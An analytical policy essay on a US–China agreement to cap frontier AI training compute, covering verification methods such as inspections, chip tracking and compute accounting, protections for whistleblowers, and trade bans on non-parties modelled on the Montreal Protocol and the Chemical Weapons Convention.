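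In China, responsibility for AI is divided among the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army, and none has clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Asia Society blames this kind of gap for the failure of the first official US–Chinese AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff ran the American side, no technical agency with power over AI models continued the work, and the talks ended after the change of president. That explanation is plausible, but Trump might have dropped a Biden initiative even if it had been better staffed.

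An agreement could require each government to name one agency, give it technical staff and grant it legal power over large training runs. Congress would have to create the American agency by law and guarantee its budget, or the next president could strip it of staff and money. A Chinese agency wouldn't be independent of the Communist Party, and a treaty that demanded independence would probably fail. The agency could still be competent, however. China's nuclear regulators also answer to party-led ministries, and they work with international inspectors.

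### People who report a breach

Engineers would probably know about a forbidden training run before any inspector did. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects large developers' employees who report catastrophic risks. Its author, Scott Wiener, won a seat in the House in November, so Congress may soon consider a national version. But such laws protect reports to American authorities. An engineer who gave classified evidence of an American violation to an international body with Chinese staff could go to prison.

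The Chinese engineer's position would be worse. China's laws on espionage and state secrets cover a wide range of information, the penalties are severe, and the courts don't rule against the Communist Party in such cases. The engineer's relatives could suffer too. Before the 2003 war, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview scientists in private and to take them and their families abroad. Few scientists accepted private interviews, even though Iraq turned out to have no active weapons programmes to hide.

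Each party could promise not to prosecute anyone who reported a violation to the treaty body, and other parties could offer asylum. The promise would be credible in the United States, where journalists and courts would notice if the government broke it. In China, protection would depend almost entirely on asylum, and therefore on whether engineers could travel. The arrangement would therefore help Beijing learn about American cheating more than it would help Washington learn about Chinese cheating. American negotiators may call this unfair, but it would also make their country's promise to follow the treaty easier to believe, and they could ask for something in return, such as more inspections in China.

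### Making early exit costly

Two governments that don't trust each other can exchange concessions in small steps. Suppose that at each of ten steps, each side gives up something it values at 6 and the other values at 10, for instance by opening another tenth of its large data centres to inspection. A side that cheats at the first step saves 6 but loses the net gain of 4 from each of the nine remaining steps, or 36 in all. A single large exchange would not deter cheating in this way, because a side could receive everything at once and keep its own 60 without losing any later gains.

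The protection weakens near the end. At the ninth step a side that cheats saves 6 and loses only 4, and at the tenth it loses nothing. Each side can foresee this and may cheat earlier, before the other does. The exchange works better if it has no last step, so the parties would do well to include recurring benefits, such as chip export licences that the United States renews each year while China complies. Beijing would want protection against a president who refused to renew them for unrelated reasons, as Trump did with the Iran waivers.

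Deposits would address the imbalance in the Iran deal more directly. Each government could place chips in a monitored data centre in a third country and forfeit them if it left early. A hundred thousand H100s are worth around $3 billion. Because chips keep improving, replacing that computing power would cost about a quarter less after a year, so both sides would have to keep adding more. Three billion dollars is also a small sum for either government. The threat of losing it might discourage a president from leaving to please his supporters, but it wouldn't stop a government that believed it was months away from a decisive lead.

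## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

A government will accept a limit on AI training only if it can check that its rivals are complying too. But inspectors who can find a forbidden training run can also learn other things about a data centre, such as how its models work or how an enemy could disable it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) argues that this conflict between checking compliance and protecting secrets is the main obstacle to arms control.

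Their argument implies that each state needs a certain amount of access to its rival's sites and will tolerate only a certain amount of access to its own. If the access needed exceeds the access tolerated, the two will keep competing even though both would be better off with a limit. Better inspection methods can help by detecting cheating with less access or by making the same access less dangerous.

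States have abused inspection access before. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. AI inspections could give away even more, because a rival that copied a trained model would have the model itself, while a spy who learns how a warhead works still needs uranium or plutonium to build one.

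AI is also hard to inspect because its civilian and military uses look alike. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that almost every technology has both kinds of use, yet states have limited many of them. They think it matters how easily outsiders can tell a military use from a civilian one and how widely the technology is spread through the armed forces and the economy, because inspectors need more access when the uses are hard to tell apart, and that access exposes more secrets when the technology is widespread.

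AI chips are hard to inspect for two reasons. Their civilian and military uses are difficult to tell apart, and inspectors could expose unrelated secrets by entering a data centre that may serve a bank, a hospital and an army. A compute cap removes part of the first problem because it applies to every model whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only need to know how much computation went into training a model. They would still have to enter the data centre, so the cap doesn't solve the second problem.

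### How rivals inspected each other in the past

The United States and the Soviet Union began with limits they could check from space. Two 1972 agreements, the ABM Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles, let each side monitor the other with its "national technical means", mainly satellites, and banned interference with that monitoring. Arms treaties up to New START kept that ban, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*.

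The 1972 Interim Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers but not warheads, because satellites could count silos but couldn't see inside them. The limit was easy to check but left out much of the danger, and both countries then fitted more warheads to each missile. Satellites can likewise count large data centres but can't show what the chips are computing, so a compute cap would need on-site access from the start.

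The Soviet Union long regarded on-site inspections as spying. In the talks that led to the 1963 nuclear test ban, the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to investigate suspicious tremors, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. They couldn't agree, so the treaty did not ban underground tests.

By 1987 Gorbachev was willing to accept much more. The INF Treaty, which eliminated land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and 10 a year for the last five. Each side could also keep inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant at Votkinsk still made a permitted missile that resembled a banned one, so American inspectors checked what left the gate. They could X-ray part of a missile and open up to eight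 containers a year, but they couldn't walk around the factory. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political change at home, such as a new leader, can create uncertainty that makes arms control possible.

START I, signed in 1991, also limited warheads. Each side could make 15 inspections a year to check the other's declarations and 10 to count the warheads on selected missiles. The host could cover the warheads so that inspectors could count them without seeing their design. New START allowed 18 inspections a year in total, and the two sides had carried out 328 when the pandemic halted inspections in 2020. They never resumed, and in 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, as *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts.

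The Chemical Weapons Convention extended this kind of protection to private industry. Its rules on "managed access" let the host country remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit the number of buildings that inspectors enter. The host can also limit chemical tests to checking whether a listed substance is present, which keeps the plant's other chemistry secret. If it withholds something, it must try to prove its compliance another way. This is probably the best model for AI, since data centres also hold trade secrets and inspectors would again need only a yes-or-no answer.

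Any member of the convention can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and that state can't refuse. Scher notes that no member has used this right. The right may still deter some cheating, but nobody knows how it would work between great powers.

Nuclear inspections had a different weakness, because until the 1990s the IAEA mainly checked the nuclear material that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, it learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site its inspectors already visited. The agency responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol. States that accept it declare much more, including the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask for access at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site, and can take swabs to check for traces of undeclared work. The host can again use managed access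 to protect its secrets.

More than 140 states have brought an Additional Protocol into force. China did so in 2002 and the United States in 2009, though as recognised nuclear powers they have much lighter obligations under theirs than other states. The United States has also let a rival inspect its missile bases. China has hosted nuclear and chemical inspectors but has never let a rival inspect its missile forces, so it might find American inspectors in its data centres harder to accept.

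### Declaring chips and data centres

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification for limits on AI. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, and several together would make up for one another's failures.

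Companies and governments would first declare their large clusters of chips and report what they had run on them. Declarations alone wouldn't reveal cheating, but any large undeclared cluster would be a breach, so inspectors who found one wouldn't have to prove what it was for.

A list of sites would reveal relatively little secret information. It could help an enemy choose targets, but Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same risk. Reports on chip use are far more sensitive because they would include model weights, data and code. Inspectors would have to test these records inside secure systems without being able to copy them.

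Governments could exchange lists of sites now. Scher suggests adding statements, signed by at least five employees from different divisions of a company, that the company is doing no forbidden research. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts similarly. He considers the employee statements inexpensive but ineffective against a highly competent adversary.

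The agreement would also have to set the size at which owners must declare a cluster. Baker and colleagues designed their methods for thousands of chips running for months. Scher and colleagues propose a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, which would give inspectors far more sites to visit and much less room for error.

### Tracing chips from the factory

New chips are easier to control than old ones because inspectors could record each one at the factory and track it through testing, packaging and installation in a declared data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that such a system would be technically sufficient today, partly because the parties could halt production if tracking failed. The paper sets aside legal and commercial obstacles, which would be considerable because halting production would hurt the whole industry.

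*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* compares two ways to check that chips stay where they belong. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras. The inspectors could start immediately, but the host would have to let them into the building.

Alternatively, each chip could answer signals from servers around the world. Signals can't travel faster than light, so the response times limit how far away the chip can be. This would expose less, since nobody would need to enter the building and the chip might reveal only its general location. But each chip would prove its identity with a secret digital key, and chips would probably need better security to protect that key from a foreign government.

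Existing chips are a bigger problem. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that researchers have linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest, though this figure is a rough guess.

Most of the missing chips probably belong to many small owners with nothing to hide. The uncertainty is still large, because 100,000 H100s could reach the main cap in the MIRI draft in seven hours. Tracking should therefore begin well before a limit takes effect, since every month of delay adds chips that inspectors will later have to find.

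### Finding undeclared sites

Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission. The great powers already photograph each other, so this exposes hardly any additional secrets. *How to Catch a GPU* describes a test in which a program used satellite images to recognise every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample. A data centre of that size could hold about 10,000 H100s. Smaller sites are harder to recognise.

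Aircraft could take sharper pictures if the host opened its airspace. Electricity companies could report customers that use a lot of power day and night, but many factories also fit that description, so inspectors would mostly use these records to decide where to look next.

Finding a site is harder when a government is trying to hide it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that it can't rule out even large hidden sites. It describes finding them as the part of verification most likely to fail as better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed. Scher also calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Both rely on public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

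Those agencies would probably do much of the searching. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from them. But Washington might not want to reveal how it had found a Chinese site, and other governments might not take its word. An inspection would solve both problems, because inspectors could establish the facts without using secret evidence. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host's consent, could approve such searches. This would help block requests that were really attempts at spying, though the judge would have to decide quickly.

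Smaller countries could rely on the two powers to watch each other, since each would want to know if the other was cheating. That would not protect them if both powers decided to ignore the agreement.

### Checking what declared chips computed

Most AI chips would be in declared data centres, where inspectors would have to find out whether the chips were training models or serving users. One method is compute accounting, in which inspectors calculate how much computation the chips could have done, subtract what the declared work needed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a forbidden training run.

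At a large site, inspectors' accounting of computation has to be very accurate. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 100,000 of them perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ in a week. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would use 4% of that, so inspectors would have to account for 96% of the week's computation to rule one out.

A higher cap would be much easier to check, because a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy the whole site for about four weeks and inspectors could hardly miss it. But a lower cap gives more warning of a dangerous model, so negotiators must trade early warning against ease of verification.

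Inspectors also need to know that the declared work is genuine. They could choose random segments of it, run them again and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust the chips used for this. Baker and colleagues propose small "trusted clusters", in which the inspectors supply and guard the chips while the inspected side controls what information leaves the building. That information might be only "pass" or "fail", much as a chemical inspector's test can be limited to reporting listed substances. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) similarly proposes combining a data centre that both sides have verified with simple monitoring devices in all the others.

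Inspectors might be able to verify a compute cap without seeing any code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry users' text but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a model efficiently across many groups. A single group of 128 H100s would take more than seven months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would check the wiring and then monitor it, while the owner kept its models private. But these data centres would be of little use for large training runs that the agreement allowed.

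The table compares the main methods for declared sites.

| Method | What it could detect | Cost in secrecy | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Chips that someone has moved, rewired or switched on without permission | High, unless the host can escort inspectors and cover equipment | Ready |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Wiring that would allow a large training run | Low, since inspectors see no code or models | Needs small changes to existing hardware |
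| Power and other sensors | More computation than the declared work needs | Fairly low, if both sides have vetted the sensors | Partly unsolved; readings are imprecise |
| Re-running samples of work | False reports of what the chips did | Moderate, since models and code enter the trusted cluster | Needs trusted clusters and better tests for faked work |
| Devices that read traffic between chips | Traffic that doesn't match the declared work | Moderate, since a compromised device could spy | Small pilot |
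| Security features in chips | In principle, any undeclared work on the chip | Low if the features are secure, high if they aren't | Probably not secure enough against a government |

Built-in security features could give inspectors the most information, because a chip could keep a signed record of everything it ran. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have built or announced versions of the technology, and the UK AI Security Institute used it in a pilot with Anthropic to test AI safety confidentially. But 55 weaknesses were disclosed in Intel's and AMD's versions in 2024 alone. Hardware flaws often can't be repaired, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. China and the United States would also have to trust each other's chip designs.

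Separate monitoring devices would avoid part of this problem, since owners could add them to existing chips. Both sides could use the same simple, published design and take random samples apart to look for hidden functions. The most accurate version might need a device for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions. One device per rack of servers would be cheaper but less accurate.

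Some of this equipment is now being tried out. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026), the hardware firm Amodo describes its pilot, which combines traffic monitoring with re-running work on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat monitoring methods. The team publishes its results, including failures. This trial is particularly useful because the methods would have to work against a government that wanted to defeat them. However, both companies would benefit from more spending on verification, and a rack is tiny compared with a frontier data centre.

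Researchers describe the readiness of verification methods differently, but their findings are largely compatible. *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that many agreements could be verified without speculative advances, some with existing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says most methods need years of research, but adds that physical access can often replace the missing technology. Scher and colleagues likewise would begin by giving inspectors continuous access to the chips and rely more on built-in monitoring later. An agreement signed soon would therefore be more intrusive than one signed after several years of research.

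The two governments could shorten the wait by testing equipment together. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other side's test site. The experiment helped the two countries agree on how to verify a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests, and the treaty took effect in 1990. A similar trial for AI could use old models that neither side would mind exposing.

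### Interviewing staff and checking research

Interviews need no new technology. Hundreds of people work on a large model, and inspectors can look for contradictions in what they say. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit. The two sides could agree on a narrow set of questions to protect secrets. Nobody knows how reliable interviews would be, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how well they can lie.

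Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. This would protect secrets, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. Baker and colleagues recommend regular personal contact between inspectors and staff, which would make it harder for an employer to keep potential whistleblowers away from inspectors. If inspectors also chose staff at random and spoke to each one alone, an interview would not by itself make anyone look like an informant.

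Scientists have not shown that polygraphs are reliable for screening staff. Better lie detectors would make interviews more useful, and Scher lists research on them as an option, but Baker and colleagues advise against developing the technology because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right for an agreement that includes authoritarian states, which could use the devices on dissidents.

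Financial rewards might encourage more people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty would need a separate source of money for rewards, since a government caught cheating might never pay a fine.

Staff would matter even more if the agreement restricted research. Scher lists 28 ways to check or support such restrictions. He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would work best for finding secret projects, and automated checks would work best at known AI companies. For example, an AI system could read all of a company's code and report only suspected violations to inspectors. The inspectors would need to be sure that the system had received all the code and that nobody could mislead it. Full-time inspectors could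 also work inside the companies, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

Scher also proposes that inspectors look for new methods in the training runs at declared sites. A secret team might still invent a better technique but would struggle to use it on the largest clusters without inspectors noticing. The same inspections could therefore help enforce both the compute cap and the research restrictions.

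He guesses that a criminal ban would reduce the effort spent on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its previous level, and calls the figure speculative. The ban would mainly deter companies and academics. Scientists in a secret government programme would have less to fear from the law, because they would work for the government that enforces it.

As AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know about any secret project, so interviews and whistleblowers will reveal less. Baker and colleagues expect that people will still manage organisations and maintain data centres, and some of them could notice a violation. Even so, verification will depend more on finding the chips and checking what they do.

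### How much detection is enough

Verification doesn't have to find every violation. It only has to make cheating a bad bet. Suppose each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a breach, whatever the others find. The chance that *n* inspections find it is

*d* = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

Three inspections give a 49% probability of detection, and ten give 89%. For comparison, the IAEA has used 20% as its standard for a low probability of detection and 90% for a high one.

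Suppose a successful violation is worth 10 to the government that commits it, and inspectors detect violations with probability *d*. If they detect the breach in time, the government loses the gain and incurs a penalty *P*, so it expects a net loss from cheating when *dP* > 10(1 − *d*). If they detect it too late, the government incurs the penalty but keeps the gain, so it expects a net loss only when *dP* > 10.

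| Inspections | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if inspectors are in time | Penalty needed if they are too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 50 |
| 3 | 49% | 10.5 | 20.5 |
| 10 | 89% | 1.2 | 11.2 |

When inspectors come too late, the penalty has to exceed 10, however many inspections there are. The penalty can be slightly smaller with three timely inspections than with ten late ones. Timely inspection is especially important for AI because a government can keep copies of a finished model.

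The quality of inspections matters as much as their number. Before the 1963 test ban, Moscow offered three inspections and Washington wanted seven. If each inspection had a 20% chance of finding a breach, three would have had a 49% chance of finding one, and seven a 79% chance. But three inspections with a 40% chance each would have had a 78% chance. A government that dislikes frequent visits could therefore offer fewer but more thorough ones, if it could protect its secrets during them.

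These calculations assume that inspections fail independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50% chance that the method can't detect the breach at all, and that otherwise each inspection has a 40% chance of finding it. A single inspection still finds the breach 20% of the time, but the chance that at least one of ten finds it drops from 89% to about 50%. Adding a different method would then help more than repeating the same one, which is why Baker and colleagues want several independent layers.

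They also point out that a violator will choose the part of the system where detection is least likely. If inspectors had an 89% chance of finding a breach at a declared site but only a 20% chance of finding an undeclared one, the overall chance of catching the violator would be about 20%. More inspections at declared sites would hardly deter such a violator. Spending more on finding undeclared sites could help, but *How to Catch a GPU* warns that progress there may be harder than elsewhere. Tracking new chips could then be a better investment, because it would leave fewer chips for undeclared sites.

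More inspections also produce more false alarms. If each has a 2% chance of wrongly suggesting a breach, ten have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm. A government that expected a heavy penalty after the first alarm might refuse to sign, even if it meant to comply. Baker and colleagues propose first asking the suspected state for an explanation, then investigating more closely, before the parties impose even a partial penalty.

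## Restricting trade with states that stay out

Inspectors can visit only states that agree to admit them. A state that never signs an AI agreement can buy chips and train openly, so the parties need a way to make staying out disadvantageous. The Montreal Protocol banned trade with non-parties in the chemicals it controlled, and every country eventually joined.

### How the Montreal trade bans worked

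Article 4 of the protocol introduced the bans in stages. From January 1990, parties could no longer import CFCs or halons from non-parties. Without this rule, a manufacturer could have moved its factory to a non-party and sold the chemicals back to its old customers.

The Montreal Protocol's export ban was much narrower at first. In the original text, UNEP's *Article 4*, it applied only to developing countries that had joined, starting in 1993. Richer parties could still sell to non-parties, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports when calculating their consumption (production plus imports minus exports), so the sales used up their own allowance. OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains that this gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join. A later amendment extended the ban to every party.

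The parties then listed six kinds of product containing the chemicals, including refrigerators, car air conditioners and most aerosols. The list took effect in May 1992, and the parties had a year to ban imports of these products from non-parties.

The parties also considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them. This would have covered a wide range of goods, because manufacturers used CFCs for purposes as different as cleaning electronics and flash-freezing food. In 1993 an expert panel reported that traces of the chemicals would be very expensive to find in some products and impossible to find in others. The parties dropped the idea.

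Under paragraph 8, a non-party could avoid the trade bans if it submitted data showing that it complied fully with the limits and a meeting of the parties found that it did. Paragraph 9 of the current text, UNEP's *Article 4*, treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose limits it hasn't accepted. In 1997, 163 countries belonged to the protocol but only 72 had accepted its 1992 amendment, so 91 members counted as non-parties for the chemicals the amendment had added to the ban.

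Most of these measures have a rough equivalent for AI.

| Measure in Article 4 | What became of it | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| No imports of the chemicals from non-parties | In force from 1990 | No purchases of AI chips made in non-parties |
| No exports of the chemicals to non-parties | In force for all parties from 1993 | No sales of AI chips to non-parties |
| No imports of products containing them | In force from 1993 for six kinds of product | No renting of computing power from data centres in non-parties |
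| No imports of products made with them | Dropped in 1993 | No use of models trained above the cap, or of goods designed with them |
| No help with the technology for making them | Parties promised to discourage exports and stop subsidising them | No chip-making machines or high-bandwidth memory for non-parties |
| Exemption for non-parties that comply | Still in force | Chips for any state that keeps to the cap and admits inspectors |

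The fourth row would again cause the most trouble. A government can block a foreign AI service, but it can't tell whether a forbidden model helped to write a program or design a drug. The most valuable products of a forbidden model would therefore be hard to keep out.

### Whether the bans brought countries in

South Korea, which joined the protocol in 1992, provides the best evidence that the threat worked. It made 36% of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient, and early estimates put the cost of giving up the chemicals far above what the protocol's fund was likely to pay. But South Korea exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and its main customers, the United States and Europe, might soon have had to refuse goods made with CFCs.

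A year later, the parties dropped the idea of banning such goods, so the measure that threatened South Korea most never took effect. AI negotiators couldn't count on a threat alone working again, because a government that knows this history may wait to see whether a threatened ban is practical.

India and China, by contrast, had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, and they said they would join only if they received enough money. Apart from Mexico, very few developing countries joined before the parties agreed in 1990 to create the fund, and many joined afterwards. But the first import ban also took effect in 1990, so it is unclear from the dates alone whether the fund or the ban mattered more.

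The OECD considers it impossible to separate the effects of the fund from those of the trade bans. In its account, the fund brought in India and China, and the bans then made staying out a bad choice for almost every other state because so few trading partners remained outside. This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited to the order of events and a handful of cases. South Korea's case is unusually informative because the country later agreed not to draw on the fund.

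*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) treats the timing of ratification as a game in which each government decides in every period whether to join. Other countries' membership can speed up its decision, for instance if outsiders lose trade, or slow it down if outsiders can enjoy the benefits for free. Wagner estimated the direction and size of this effect for the Montreal Protocol, European trade agreements and German investment treaties. The method is better suited to establishing whether countries followed one another than why, since a country that joined after its neighbours may have feared the trade bans, wanted the money or taken longer to pass a law.

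Research on trade agreements supports the general idea that losing trade can push states to join. The economist Richard Baldwin argued in the 1990s that trade agreements spread like falling dominoes, because a country that loses sales to members of an agreement wants one of its own. He and Dany Jaimovich later found evidence of this in data on free-trade agreements. But those countries joined to gain trade, while a state that joined an AI agreement would also have to accept limits on its frontier AI training.

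### The tipping point

A trade ban could change the outcome in the earlier example of ten states. Each state that joined lost 10 and gained 3 from its own restraint, a net loss of 7, and the coalition stopped growing at four members.

Suppose that losing all its trade in the controlled goods would cost a state 20. If members account for a share *s* of that trade, staying out costs 20*s*, so joining pays when

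20*s* > 7

That happens once *s* exceeds 35%. If the ten states trade equally with one another, four members account for four-ninths of an outsider's trade, or 44%. A fifth state would therefore join, giving a sixth an even stronger reason to join, and so on until all ten are in. The total gain would then rise from 80 to 200, and no state would lose any trade because none would be left outside.

This calculation leaves out a cost of joining. A new member has to stop trading with the states that are still outside, which costs it 20(1 − *s*). Joining then pays only when

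20*s* > 7 + 20(1 − *s*)

which requires *s* to exceed 67.5%. A coalition of four would now fall apart, because each member would lose more from the trade it gave up than it gained from the others' restraint. At least eight states would have to join together before each was better off staying.

The table shows how the tipping point depends on what exclusion costs.

| Cost of losing all the trade | Share members need if joining costs no trade | Share members need if joining ends trade with outsiders |
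|---|---|---|
| 5 | Joining never pays | Joining never pays |
| 10 | 70% | 85% |
| 20 | 35% | 67.5% |
| 50 | 14% | 57% |

Barrett's 1997 model of trade sanctions has a similar tipping point. Countries have little reason to join until enough others have joined, and then they all have reason to. An entry-into-force rule can help by delaying the ban until enough states have ratified to pass the tipping point.

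Members must also be willing to carry out the ban even though it costs them sales. In his 2008 article on climate treaties, Barrett says trade restrictions can be used either to stop polluting production from moving abroad or to punish a state for staying out. He doubts that members would impose severe punishments, or that others would see them as legitimate.

A threat to ban chip sales to non-parties would be easier to believe, because the ban would help the parties even if it persuaded no state to join. Every chip they withheld would make dangerous training outside the agreement a little harder. Chip companies would still lobby against the ban to protect their sales, and their governments might give in if the danger seemed distant.

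Differences between countries can also prevent this result. *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?* (Eichner and Pethig, 2015) uses a numerical model with two groups of countries that differ in fuel demand and environmental damage. Threatening an embargo sometimes held together a global agreement that would otherwise have failed, but in other cases the threat was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. Countries differ at least as much in AI, so the example of ten equal states shows how a tipping point works but not where it lies.

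### Chemical weapons and hazardous waste

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how a trade ban can turn companies into supporters of a treaty. It sorts chemicals into three lists by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Members can't trade the most dangerous chemicals with non-members. Since 2000 the ban has also covered the second list, which includes weapons ingredients that also have some commercial uses. Exporters of chemicals on the third list, which are made in large quantities, need an assurance that buyers in non-member states won't use them for weapons.

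In early 1997 the Chemical Weapons Convention was about to take effect without the United States. American chemical companies pressed the Senate to approve it, even though they would have to admit inspectors if the country joined. Their trade association warned that they could lose about $600 million a year in sales if it stayed out. The Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Trade wasn't the only reason, since President Clinton had campaigned hard for approval and the Republican leader supported it after winning concessions.

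The Basel Convention of 1989, which controls the movement of hazardous waste between countries, also bans trade with non-members. But Article 11 lets a member trade with a non-member under a separate agreement that protects the environment equally well. The United States signed the convention in 1990 but never ratified it, because Congress didn't pass the law needed to carry it out. American companies still trade waste with Canada, Mexico and other rich countries under separate agreements, so they have had much less reason to press for ratification than the chemical companies had.

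An AI agreement should not let each party make its own exceptions. The Montreal Protocol's exemption is safer than the Basel Convention's because the parties decide on it together and the outside state must keep the same limits they do. If the United States could exempt one friendly government and China another, most states outside the agreement would probably find a party willing to exempt them.

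### What a chip ban could achieve

A chip ban would need only a few participating countries to work, because few countries supply leading chips or the memory and machines needed to make them. If these suppliers took part, an outsider would lose nearly all its access to new leading chips, while a new member would lose little by cutting its trade with the remaining outsiders. The lower tipping points in the table are therefore more relevant.

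The ban would also hurt an outsider in more ways than the cap would hurt a member. A member could still buy chips to run models for its hospitals, companies and schools, as long as inspectors could check the chips. An outsider would lose those uses too. Most states don't train frontier models, so they would lose little by joining. If a state would lose 20 times as much from being cut off from all chip trade as from joining, joining would be worthwhile once members controlled more than 5% of that trade.

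However, the ban would stop only new chips. A non-party that already had 100,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month, and those chips would keep working for years. Restricting trade in CFCs also affected owners of old refrigerators, who needed more of the chemical to service them. The parties would therefore have to restrict chip sales well before a potential holdout built up a large stock.

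Smuggling would weaken the ban as well. The OECD reported an estimate that 20,000 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals were traded illegally each year in the 1990s. Smugglers disguised much of this as legal trade, for instance by labelling new CFCs as recycled. AI chips are even more valuable for their size than these chemicals, so a chip ban would depend on tracking each chip from the factory.

### The American rules of November 2026

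The United States already restricts chip sales on a large scale. Before November, it required licences to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, or to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). But Chinese companies could generally still rent chips abroad that someone else owned.

A rule that took effect on 19 November closes most of that gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give companies from China, or certain other countries such as Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. At the 40% utilisation assumed earlier, that many chips would take 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and just over a year to reach 10²⁵. The limit would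 still allow training at the cap in the MIRI draft but make a frontier run very slow.

Some features of the rule would be useful in an agreement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) explains that data centres count as one if they share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid the limit by splitting a site in two. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts serving restricted customers. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that exporters should keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. Parties to an agreement could use the same records to find out whether a company from a non-party was renting chips inside a member state.

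The rule also puts trade pressure on third countries. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because American officials consider them likely smuggling routes. The United Arab Emirates needs them too, except for deals involving only approved organisations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The US government can add more countries, and says it may restrict imports from those that tolerate evasion. None of these countries had a say in the rule. They would probably accept similar restrictions more readily in a treaty that specified how to get them lifted.

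### How China responded

China's Foreign Ministry called the US rule on AI chips "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", as Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips* reports. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

A week later, however, China extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Manufacturers use these materials in chips and military equipment. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, according to *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash* in the Hindustan Times. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the trade truce alive but could still escalate if Washington's next move on chips went further.

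China can also punish companies for obeying foreign controls. Decree 835, which its cabinet issued in April, lets the authorities act against those who help carry out foreign measures that Beijing considers an improper use of legal power. Khaama Press' *US warns firms on China risks as South Asia watches* reports an American warning that companies and their executives could face criminal charges, seizure of assets and travel bans. Beijing might therefore punish a data centre in Malaysia that turned away Chinese customers to satisfy Washington.

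As these responses show, a trade ban would work differently if China were inside the agreement. If China stayed out, it could retaliate by restricting mineral exports and pressuring companies in third countries. If it joined, it would apply the chip ban under its own law, and the parties could threaten to withhold Chinese minerals as well as American chips.

### Offering China chips in return for joining

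Current American export controls target China, the country that an agreement most needs. They were not written as a penalty for refusing to join one, and China can't get them lifted by accepting a compute cap. If the United States kept them in place after China signed, China would be subject to both the cap and the controls, so it would have little reason to sign.

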